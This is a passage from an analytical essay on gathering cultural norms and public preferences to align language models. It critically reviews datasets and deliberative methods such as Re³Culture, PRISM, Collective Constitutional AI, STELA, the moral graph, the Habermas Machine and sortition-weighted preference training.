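| Students' questions, with an instruction to assume a Portuguese context | 63.3% | 60.9% |

The students' questions separated the two models much better than the BLEnD questions did. But once the researchers told the models to assume a Portuguese context, the fine-tuned model lost its lead. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved even more, from 35.8% to 77.7%. Much of what had looked like missing knowledge was therefore a failure to assume that a question in European Portuguese was about Portugal. That is a nuisance for someone in Lisbon, but it isn't evidence that the web lacks the answers, since facts like the date of the revolution are very easy to find online.

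The low scores were also partly deliberate, since the students were told in their guidelines to prefer questions that ChatGPT and similar models got wrong. And the questions are about facts, not norms. The test written by members of the culture clearly revealed a weakness that the adapted test had missed. But to find norms missing from the web, the writers would need to ask about things people in that culture know but haven't written down.

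### A check that web text could fail

Suppose a developer has collected 100 norm statements about a Taiwanese city from the web. A good test would start by asking new respondents, including people who never post online, what a newcomer is likely to get wrong. They would answer before seeing the list, since they might otherwise only confirm or correct what was on it. The interviews should be separate so that nobody copies a confident neighbour.

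The interviewer could then go through the statements on the list, asking separately what respondents do, what they think others do and what others would think of a breach. The consensus model can show which of these topics have a shared answer. If residents confirm 80 of the 100 statements, the list is 80% accurate by their account. If they also volunteer 50 customs and only 20 of those are on the list, it covers 40% of those customs, a figure that a benchmark built from the web would not provide.

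Some of the norms also need observation, because respondents may all profess the same rule whether or not they follow it. A researcher could stand in a clock shop and ask buyers whom the clocks are for. If many are presents, the answers might show that people give clocks to their sisters but not to their mothers-in-law. Conduct inside the home is much harder to observe, and the developer should mark norms about it as unobserved rather than confirmed.

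The developer also needs to break down the results by group. Suppose 80 townspeople and 20 villagers from the surrounding district consider one of the statements, and 85 of the 100 agree. Those 85 could be 72 of the townspeople (90%) and only 13 of the villagers (65%). With so few villagers, the margin of error on their figure is about 21 percentage points either way, even if the researcher chose them at random. The developer would need to interview many more villagers than their share of the population would suggest, and they are probably the hardest people to reach through a website.

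## Asking members of a community directly

A developer who asks people directly still has to choose whom to ask, which situations to ask about and how to use the answers. Each choice can reintroduce some of the problems with web text.

Yao and colleagues documented their choices in building the Re³Culture dataset unusually well. People from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in questionnaires about their values, wrote down rules of behaviour for topics such as family and work, and answered the kinds of questions users ask chatbots.

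Three earlier projects mainly asked people to judge a model's answers rather than write their own. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people chat with language models in late 2023 and rate the replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta. (This is not the Zhang who led NORMCRAFT.) OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that compared people's rankings of answers with what the Model Spec would recommend.

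| Project | People | Who wrote the questions | Who wrote the answers | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Participants | 21 language models | 8,011 rated conversations |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | Researchers and participants | Language models | 233,319 comparisons |
| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 in 19 countries | OpenAI | Language models | Rankings, reasons and proposed changes to the Spec |
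| Re³Culture | 924 in four countries | Mostly existing datasets | Participants | 6,402 answers and 21,631 rules |

### Who gets asked

Yao and colleagues first looked at Prolific, the recruitment site PRISM had used. The site had only dozens of people from China and from Singapore, so they paid local annotation firms to find participants. The firms charged about $15 an hour per participant in China and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. Those prices included recruitment and management, so the participants received less.

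Each participant had to complete 12 situated answers or work for three hours. At $20 an hour, three hours from 150 people in each of 124 countries would cost about $1.1 million. That is four times the earlier estimate for one short session each, but it covers most of the overheads the estimate left out. A large AI company could still easily afford it.

The researchers decided who belonged to a culture from a combination of nationality, ethnicity, place and length of residence, main language, family background and the person's own sense of identity. This would probably have excluded many of the long-settled emigrants who may be the source of NormAd's etiquette rules. In *CommunityBench* (2026), a test built on Reddit content, three paid annotators instead read a written profile of a community and judged which of two responses fitted it better. They were told to rely only on the profile, so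 they were not judging as members of the community.

Re³Culture also screened out anyone who wasn't at least somewhat familiar with large language models, because the researchers wanted informed answers from likely users. That makes sense for a product, but it excludes many of the people whose norms are hardest to find online. The researchers balanced the sample by age, gender, region and ethnicity, but not by education or income. In China they used five broad regions, without separating towns from villages. In Japan and South Korea they only separated the big metropolitan areas from everywhere else, so a farmer could fill the same place in the sample as an accountant in a mid-sized city. Participants also had to be willing to spend hours writing explanations, which probably deterred people who rarely write anything long.

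All 924 people completed the questionnaires, but the dataset's averages imply that only about 504 gave situated answers: 134 in China, 100 in Japan, 97 in South Korea and 173 in Singapore. Yao and colleagues don't claim to have reproduced any national population.

Such a panel may be as selective as the web, and both probably miss the same people, such as old women in villages, but the panel's organisers know whom they asked. Re³Culture stores each participant's age, ethnicity, religion, occupation and place of birth, whereas CultureBank's form had no field for the writer. If organisers see that only six participants are farmers, they can recruit more, though this helps only if the new recruits resemble other farmers.

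More representative samples are possible. For a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues at Meta had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to each population by age, gender, education and region. The Community Alignment dataset is less representative. Only 2,215 of its 3,603 annotators belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

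### Who chooses the situations

PRISM let participants talk about whatever they liked, though it asked them to include some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. Their choices revealed regional differences. Americans, for instance, asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. But when people choose their own subjects, it is hard to tell whether two of them disagree or are just talking about different things.

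Yao and colleagues prepared a pool of questions instead. They drew on logs of real conversations with chatbots, on PRISM, on questions that models had invented and on nearly 23,000 records from CultureBank, so some of the situations probably go back to comments on TikTok. A language model, GPT-5.2, then did much of the screening:

1. It kept questions whose answers depended on values or social norms.
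2. It searched the web for people discussing each situation, scored the situation's plausibility from 1 to 5 and dropped anything below 3.
3. Several models answered as members of different cultures, and a question survived only if their answers differed enough.
4. The remaining questions had to involve a trade-off recognised by established theories of cultural values.

Participants chose from the remaining questions. They could answer a question only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for importance in their culture, for distinctiveness and for plausibility in real life.

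In a check against 100 human-labelled questions, the first step removed 12 of the 55 it should have kept. That may do little harm if the losses were random. The second and third steps are more worrying because their losses are probably systematic. The second step will tend to give a low plausibility score to a situation that people face but never write about, although the prompt warned the model that a lack of web evidence wasn't conclusive. The third step relies on the models' existing picture of each culture and, like CultureBank's prompt, removes situations that people handle much the same way everywhere. Participants could reject a question, but they couldn't restore one that the screening had removed.

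The residents had more freedom when writing rules. For each topic they chose, they wrote three to five rules in forms such as "people should avoid ..." and ranked them by importance. These 21,631 rules are probably the best place in the dataset to look for norms missing from the web. A developer could compare the Japanese rules with CultureBank's entries on Japan and count how many are new.

The 6,402 situated answers cover 4,219 questions, an average of about 1.5 per question. That is too few to show how opinion in a country divides on any one question, or to apply the cultural consensus model. Community Alignment is stronger in this respect, with at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts.

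### Choosing between ready-made answers

Zhang and colleagues at Meta show how the options on offer limit what we can learn from people's choices, using the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model writes four secular replies, a religious user can only pick the best of them, and the dataset will record a preference for a secular answer.

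To find out how often this might happen, the researchers compared YouGov's 15,000 respondents with 21 language models. The respondents chose between replies selected to express different values, and their preferences varied widely within every country. The models' own replies in English nearly all leaned towards secular views and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four replies to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values.

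As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment. The models they tested are old, and current ones may behave differently, but any project that offers people a fixed set of replies could have the same weakness. People also still see only a language model's version of a traditional reply, so a widow in Brazil might want words of comfort that none of the four replies contains.

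Even when people are offered varied replies, their choices don't reveal their reasons. Yao and colleagues reanalysed the PRISM conversations about values and controversies, using a model to classify the reasons in participants' written feedback. Participants cited agreement with their values in only 11.4% of the feedback, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness, 29.5% for factual accuracy and 17.4% for fluency, with some giving several reasons. They didn't reliably mention values more often when the two replies differed more in values. The share was 5.7% in the quarter of cases where the replies differed least, 15.5% and 13.9% in the next two quarters, and 10.4% in the quarter where they differed most.

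The 11.4% probably understates how much values mattered. Participants in PRISM were asked what had been good, bad or missing in the conversation as a whole, not why they had preferred one reply. The models' replies were also only about 50 words long and, if the Meta team is right, tended to express similar values. Even so, a developer who treats every preference as a statement of values will mostly learn which answers people found useful.

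Re³Culture asked participants directly for the reasons behind their answers. They picked the values relevant to a question, ranked them, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid. One participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared mainly about accuracy, and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order, so they might well disagree about a true report that was likely to cause a panic.

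### What people think, and what they think others think

Each Re³Culture participant answered twice, first describing what their community broadly recognises or expects and then giving their own view. Web pages rarely separate the two. If 70 of 100 people in Taipei said they wouldn't mind being given a clock, but only 20 believed their neighbours wouldn't mind, the developer would learn that the taboo rests partly on people misjudging one another's views, as the husbands in Riyadh did about wives working.

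The two answers still don't cover everything in Bicchieri's account of norms. The instructions for the community answer combine "values, social norms, judgments, and behavioral practices", so that answer can mix what the neighbours do with what they would think of someone who broke a norm. Neither answer records what the participant does, so the objection that interviews collect professed norms is correct. LaPiere's hotel owners could have given both answers without revealing whom they would admit.

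Asking about concrete situations should help somewhat, because people's general values are a poor guide to their particular judgements. Participants completed a standard questionnaire that measures ten broad values, such as conformity and self-direction. Yao and colleagues had a model sort the values in participants' answers about concrete situations into the same ten categories, then checked whether the questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher. It was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

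Some of that failure may come from the measurement, since the model could misclassify a value and the rankings were coarse. But people's priorities also changed with the subject. On personal life choices, self-direction received 36.1% of the emphasis and conformity 11.5%. On law, rights and social justice, conformity received 20.1% and self-direction 15.3%. We therefore can't predict well whether a woman would advise her cousin to refuse an arranged match just from knowing that she values independence. Asking for her advice would give better evidence, though she might still act differently around her family.

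The quality checks may have affected the answers too. Reviewers sent work back if more than 80% of a person's paired answers were highly similar, presumably to catch people who copied one answer into the other. But someone who agrees with her neighbours about nearly everything would also fail this check, and might invent some differences to pass. The rule didn't apply to the questionnaires, where personal and community answers also differed, so it can't explain the whole gap.

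Reviewers also rejected rules that reflected "only a very small minority viewpoint". They were supposed to accept an unusual view if an identifiable group really held it, but a reviewer who had never met the group might not have known whether it did.

### How to combine the answers

How well a single answer represents a country depends on how much people within it disagree. Yao and colleagues compared average scores on the ten values, measured on a six-point scale. Demographic groups within the same culture differed by 0.306 points on average, and cultures differed by 0.354. Asking only young people in Seoul could therefore misrepresent South Korea almost as much as asking people in another country.

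The comparison probably exaggerates the differences within countries, because averages for small groups vary more by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two random groups of 30 people from the same country would differ by about 0.16 on average, and two random groups of 200 by about 0.06. The researchers found that random subsets resembled the full sample more closely than demographic groups did, which suggests that the group differences are partly real. But some of those random subsets contained up to 80% of the sample, so they would have resembled it anyway.

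PRISM shows what can go wrong when a developer averages over such differences. Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups of participants choosing one model for everybody. In the American sample, the choices of 100 white participants looked slightly better for the population as a whole than those of a representative 100, but they were worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the four on offer.

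Re³Culture keeps individual answers instead of publishing one profile for each country, so a developer can see how people within a country disagree. The developer must still decide what a chatbot should tell someone who asks what people in Korea think.

### Simulated members

A developer could avoid recruiting people by having a language model play the members of a community. Yao and colleagues tested this with models developed for particular regions, models they had fine-tuned on cultural data, and recent models including GPT-5.6. In some prompts they asked for the views of a culture in general, and in others they described a person's age, gender and background.

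Both kinds of role-play brought the models' questionnaire answers closer to people's, but those of random subsets of real participants were closer still. The simulated people also varied less than real ones. They resembled adults under 45 more than older adults, and in Singapore they resembled Chinese, Indian and Malay participants more than members of smaller groups such as Eurasians. Small groups have less reliable averages, which could explain part of the Singapore result.

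In nearly all the cultures, the simulated answers were also closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what they themselves believed. One would expect this from a model that had learned mainly from public text, where people often describe what "everyone" thinks. But the cultural prompt asked for values "widely shared" in the culture, which accounts for some of the resemblance.

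For a developer who wants to know what people expect of one another, a source isn't necessarily flawed because it resembles what people think others believe. But it is a problem when people are wrong about what others believe, as they were in Riyadh.

### Drafts that people correct

Writing everything from scratch is slow, so many projects have people check a model's draft instead. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* to list foods, clothes, festivals and other cultural items from 29 countries. They began with Wikidata, a large open database, then asked the Gemini model for up to 300 more items per country and category.

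Checking every item would have cost too much, so Stepanyan and colleagues ranked the model's items by popularity in web searches and sent only the bottom 30% to local annotators, assuming that obscure items were more likely to be wrong or invented. Three annotators looked at each item, and it stayed if at least one recognised it as part of the culture. The researchers acknowledge that they included the other 70% unchecked.

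This is a sensible way to catch dishes that don't exist, but it would work badly for norms, because a stereotype that travel sites repeat would rank as popular and escape review. The rule that one yes is enough also suits regional dishes better than norms. If one person in three says that guests must never finish their plate, the developer needs to know how the other two answered.

In nine of the countries, the researchers also asked community members to contribute items on cuisine, clothing and festivals. This added roughly 200 items per category that the database and the model had missed.

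Drafts can also influence the people who correct them. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a given starting point. In Re³Culture, participants saw a menu of up to 12 values for each question, drawn from a list of 396. The researchers had built that list from more than 544,000 phrases that seven models wrote, many of them while playing members of 22 cultures. Each menu reserved up to three places for values that had come up when a model played someone from the participant's own culture. Participants could add their own values, but someone answering her eleventh question of the day might well settle for the ones on the menu.

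A developer could measure how much a draft anchors people's answers by giving it to a random half of the participants and giving the other half an empty box. Suppose 60% of those with the draft name "avoiding public shame" as a reason for some choice, but only 25% of those with the empty box do. The gap wouldn't all be anchoring, since a list also reminds people of things they believe but forgot to mention. Adding a few irrelevant options would help separate anchoring from reminding, because people can't be reminded of something they never thought. Re³Culture used a partial version of this test, adding two unrelated values to any menu with fewer than 12 and asking anyone who picked them to check their answer again.

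### Pay and control

Participants may give careful answers and still have no say in how their answers are used. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour, and Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 depending on country and education. Kirk and colleagues still call participation in such projects "thin" because the people whose feedback makes the models successful don't usually share in the benefits or profits. They add that effective participation requires people to be heard as well as asked.

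OpenAI's survey is a useful test of asking people directly, because the company said what it did with the results. Participants had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language, and about a third lived in the United States. Each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, but didn't comment on the Model Spec. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

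The 80% is less reassuring than it seems. If it measures agreement on pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from human preferences during training, as OpenAI points out, so it might have agreed with people even where the Spec's wording didn't require it to.

Where people and the Spec disagreed, researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI had some good reasons for keeping the decision, since a person ranking four replies about an election can't easily judge whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. Still, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way "to help keep humanity in control",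 which overstates the participants' influence because the company was free to reject the survey's results.

*The Uli Dataset* (2023) gave its annotators much more recognition. They labelled online abuse in Hindi, Tamil and English, and most were active in gender and sexual rights work in India. All are named as co-authors except one, who asked to remain anonymous. But only 16 people stayed to the end, and most came from big cities. A project that makes its annotators co-authors may find it hard to include a thousand people, and activists who know the subject well aren't typical of their communities.

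People can give accurate answers even when their participation is token. If a developer only wants to tell a clock manufacturer what people in Taipei find offensive, an accurate answer from someone with no influence over the developer is as useful as one from a co-author. Participants' influence matters more when the developer turns their answers into rules for the model's behaviour and justifies those rules by saying that the public chose them. At a minimum, the developer could then show participants the finished rule and ask whether it is what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that only checking with people in this way would settle the question.

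## Asking people after they have deliberated

People who fill in questionnaires or rate chatbot answers usually do so alone, relying on what they already know. Deliberation gives them information about the subject, other people's reasons and a chance to change their minds. Weinberg (2026) adds in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that participants must be able to speak and be heard on roughly equal terms, and should aim at the common good rather than their own advantage. The best-known format is the citizens' assembly. Its organisers choose ordinary people by lottery (*sortition*) so that the group resembles the population. Members then hear from experts, talk in small groups and make recommendations.

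Suppose 100 Taiwanese people spend a weekend deciding whether a chatbot should help write an advertisement for clocks as wedding presents. On Saturday most say no, because they expect other people to take offence. In discussion they find that hardly anyone in the room would mind, and on Sunday they vote yes. The Sunday vote is a *considered judgement*, a view held after hearing information and reasons. It's a poor guide to what would happen at a wedding in Kaohsiung the following week, because the guests didn't take part in the discussion.

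*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) also reports a shift in opinion, in a 2023 online assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population. The share who thought the country should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% before deliberation to 51% afterwards. Anyone who recorded 51% as the view of the British public would have reported a majority that probably didn't exist outside the assembly.

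The answers people give before they deliberate are better evidence of lived norms than the answers they give afterward. A developer who wants both can ask the same question before and after deliberation and store the answers separately.

### Four ways to collect considered judgements

Tessler and colleagues' project is one of four often described as deliberative. The others are *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024); *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024); and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). All four used models that are now very old, and only *STELA* had participants talk to one another.

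| Project | People | How they met one another's views | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 in the United States | Voted on one another's statements | A list of principles and a model trained on it |
| STELA | 44 in the United States | Talked in small groups by video | 38 rules for chatbots |
| Moral graph | 500 in the United States | Judged stories based on one another's values | 85 values, partly ranked |
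| Habermas Machine | 5,734 in the United Kingdom | Criticised a model's summary of the group's opinions | Short statements on political questions |

### Voting on a constitution

An AI *constitution* is a written list of principles that a developer trains a model to follow. Anthropic wrote one for its Claude models, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, wanted to see what the public would write instead.

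The researchers used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that training couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Participants couldn't reply to statements and had no experts to question.

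The researchers then chose among the 275 statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted, and each statement got a score called *group-aware consensus*, the share of the first group that agrees multiplied by the share of the second group that agrees. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other support scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which would have just missed the eventual cut-off of 0.723.

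*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring partly addresses this objection. The larger group contained about 65% of the voters, so a statement with 95% support there and 40% in the smaller group would have had the support of about three-quarters of all voters but scored only 0.38. But the score protects only the groups that the software finds. A statement that one in ten people in each group objected to would score 0.81 and go into the constitution. A small religious minority could easily be in that position.

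Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's, though the public one put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two models did about equally well at mathematics and language, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

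That drop fits the public constitution, but the researchers could not directly check whether the model followed the constitution's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Some of the principles would be hard to check anyway. Klingefjord and colleagues point to "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which people with almost any values could support.

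### Talking in small groups

Bergman and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, recruited participants from four communities (women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people) and put each community in its own groups. Experts on abuse aimed at each community suggested themes for short conversations between a user and a chatbot, which the researchers wrote with a language model. The conversations were neither plainly harmless nor plainly offensive. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were in each conversation. Then, in groups of four to six, they discussed the conversations for 90 minutes with a professional moderator and rated each one again.

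In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot says he is probably eligible. When he mentions that he has worked as a software engineer for five years, it tells him that he is no longer considered underprivileged. One participant worried that such an answer could put someone off higher education, and another wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't tell and direct the user to someone who could. A rating of 2 out of 7 would have recorded their disapproval but not their reasons.

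Two of the researchers turned such comments into rules, and outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said. When the researchers classified the STELA rules, about 21% of the entries concerned impartiality, compared with 4% or less for the rules that developers had written for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. The developers' rules focused much more on avoiding harm. Two of the developers' sets also mentioned human rights, which never came up in the STELA groups.

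The example conversations that participants discussed probably explain some of these differences. The examples were about stereotypes and unequal treatment, so it isn't surprising that participants asked for impartiality. They might have mentioned privacy if an example had shown a chatbot leaking someone's address. Bergman and colleagues also say that the process was neither "fully deliberative", since the groups didn't have to reach agreement, nor fully participatory, since participants didn't write the rules.

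### Interviews about values

Klingefjord and colleagues object to voting on short statements because two people can support "be honest" and mean different things by it. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, provided the person considers that attention part of living well and not just a means to something else.

Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices the person had made and what had mattered in them. The interview produced a *values card*, a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. One card might be about helping the girl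 find people with more life experience, and another about helping her choose without pressure.

Participants next read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in each of which someone moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most of those asked said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network is the *moral graph*. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values. If some people judge B wiser than A, and others judge C wiser than B, C gets some credit from both judgements.

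On the abortion question, women with experience of the decision most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". It rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This single example suggests that the method can find people with relevant experience without anyone naming them as experts in advance. Participants liked the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place.

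The stories are the weak point because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant who said yes may have been responding to a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the results. A developer could test for this by giving half the participants a story that runs the other way, from the supposedly wiser value to the less wise one. If most of them also said yes, the arrow between the two values would be very weak evidence that people consider one wiser than the other.

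The graph is also sparse, with 100 arrows among 85 values. Seventy percent of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, but they learned it from cards and fiction and could not ask anyone questions.

### A machine as go-between

Tessler and colleagues named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works in groups of about five:

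1. Each person privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to pick the best few.
3. The participants rank those, and each privately criticises the winner.
4. The system writes new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the participants rank them again.

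To compare the system with people, the researchers gave one member of each of 75 groups some training as a mediator and promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals and wrote shorter statements, but participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

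The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares for and against a proposal, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, but it didn't change in other groups where people only read and rated one another's opinions. The mediation therefore seems to have had an effect beyond showing people what others thought. That effect may not require a machine, because an exploratory analysis found a similar one when a human mediator had written the preferred statement.

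The online assembly used the same procedure. It had no expert witnesses, and the system can't check facts, so if everyone in a group had believed the same false figure about asylum claims, their agreed statement might well have included it. Participants exchanged reasons through the system and revised their views, but received little new information.

### A citizens' assembly without the discussion

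Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, use only the first stage of a citizens' assembly, the selection of its members. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, starts from preferences people have already given and changes whose preferences count. They applied it to PRISM, the dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot replies.

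After cleaning, the PRISM data contained 57,750 usable comparisons between replies, from 1,394 participants. The researchers set quotas for a panel matching American adults by ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel they could form within 10% of each target had 145 members. Many panels would satisfy the quotas, so an algorithm set up a lottery among them. It raised the lowest chance of selection among participants as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Participants with the same quota characteristics had the same chance.

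They then trained models in two ways:

- For the *hard panel*, they drew one panel of 145 and trained only on its members' preferences.
- For the *soft panel*, they kept everyone and weighted each person by their *inclusion probability*, meaning their chance of being picked in the lottery.

Suppose 12 people have compared the two answers to the clock manufacturer, eight from a town and four from villages, in a district where half the population lives in villages. A panel of four must have two from each. Each townsperson has a 2 in 8 chance of selection (0.25) and each villager a 2 in 4 chance (0.5). Six townspeople and one villager prefer the blunt answer. In a simple count, it wins by 7 to 5, or 58%. With the soft panel's weights, its support is

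(6 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.5,

so the apparent majority is really a tie.

A hard panel would give the same result on average, but any single draw could differ. In about 27% of draws, three of the four members would prefer the blunt answer, and in 25% at most one would.

The general proof is short. Let *L*ᵢ measure how badly a model fits person *i*'s preferences, averaged over that person's comparisons, and let πᵢ be the person's inclusion probability. Training on a hard panel of *k* people tries to reduce the average of *L*ᵢ over its members. Person *i* is on the panel in a share πᵢ of all possible draws, so the expected value of that average is

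(π₁*L*₁ + π₂*L*₂ + … + πₙ*L*ₙ) / *k*.

The inclusion probabilities add up to *k* because every panel has *k* members. The expression is therefore the average of everyone's *L*ᵢ weighted by inclusion probability, which is the quantity soft-panel training is designed to reduce.

To test the models, the researchers used the 75 principles of the public constitution from Collective Constitutional AI. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times. A model earned four points for coming first and none for coming last:

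| Trained on | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel (145 people) | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample (230 people) | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

At the largest size, the hard-panel model beat the model trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons, while the soft-panel model did so in only 52.0%. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels produce models closer to the public's values, and that the advantage grows with size.

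The gap between the two panels is puzzling because the proof shows that both methods have the same target on average. The cause may be a lucky draw, or it may be repetition. Every model got the same number of training steps, so the hard-panel model went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times. The model trained on PRISM's US sample went through its comparisons about 12 times, and the other two about twice. The scores follow the same order. The researchers partly checked for this by stopping the two small-sample models early, and the order held with slightly smaller gaps. Even then, the hard-panel model had been trained on each comparison about 12 times. The obvious control would be a model trained on 145 people drawn at random without quotas, but none of the five models was trained that way.

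Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were from the United Kingdom. A divorced Protestant teacher in Leeds could take the place of a similar teacher in Ohio. Yet this panel produced a better score on an American constitution than PRISM's US sample did, which is hard to explain if the score measures specifically American values. GPT-5.2 may have rated answers higher partly because they were better written, especially on the vaguer principles.

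The weighting is still a principled way to correct a lopsided pool, but no weighting can represent people who never joined the pool. The people counted more heavily also gave their ratings alone, without hearing any reasons.

### Who dominates a discussion

The political scientist Lynn Sanders made the best-known objection to discussion itself in "Against Deliberation" (1997), arguing that it favours people who already have authority. In studies of American juries, men tended to talk more than women, and jurors of higher social status were more likely to lead. Asking everyone to be calm and reasonable doesn't fix this, because listeners already associate some people's way of speaking with good sense. Sanders suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their own stories and the others have to listen.

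STELA's design partly answers this objection. Its moderator made sure people took turns, and an African American participant didn't have to explain racism to a mostly white group. The Habermas Machine avoids interruptions because everyone writes in private. Its revised statements also gave minority opinions a weight of 36% on average, though only 29% of participants held them.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later assessment of the system, warns, however, that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. Using writing instead of speech could then shift the advantage from confident speakers to fluent writers, who may well be many of the same people. The paper suggests letting participants see and correct the model's predictions about them.

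### Whether groups drift

*Group polarisation* is the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further after talking to one another. If it's common, a panel's considered judgement may depend heavily on who its members are. Tessler and colleagues describe the research on citizens' assemblies as mixed, with some making opinions more alike and others polarising them. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, which counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar events worldwide and cites a growing body of evidence that these reduce polarisation. They have a lot of experience with assemblies, but they aren't neutral, because they work with DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes them.

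In the Habermas Machine's groups, opinion moved on average towards the side that started with a majority. By the usual definition that is mild polarisation, even though the groups ended up less divided. The online assembly is more reassuring. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions. On asylum they tended to move in the same direction, away from the view most had started with, and on Brexit they didn't move at all. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements explained the shifts.

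This risk is higher in STELA's separate groups, because people who share a grievance may reinforce one another. A developer could hold separate meetings first, then mixed ones, and compare the results.

### Whether the format suits other societies

All four projects recruited people in the United States or the United Kingdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say it is not yet clear how well theirs would work in places such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The format relies on strangers being able to disagree openly as equals. If an organiser in the 1940s had put Ramanma, the bonded servant from Rampura, in a discussion group with his master, Ramanma would probably have agreed with whatever his master said, and this would have looked like consensus in the transcript.

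Separate groups or private writing might have helped, although Ramanma may not have been able to write. Huang and colleagues recommend adapting the language and presentation to local norms and spending more time on education where people know little about AI. But the more an organiser adapts the format to local rules about who may speak, the less equal the discussion becomes.

Some relevant experience exists elsewhere. Weinberg describes vTaiwan, which uses Polis and other tools, and tests of AI tools in the European Citizens' Panels. Both processes advise governments on policy and don't set rules for chatbots. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the results, found that the programme rested on several unspoken assumptions, and encouraged other forms of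 participation that might come from outside the technology industry.

### What it costs, and what summaries lose

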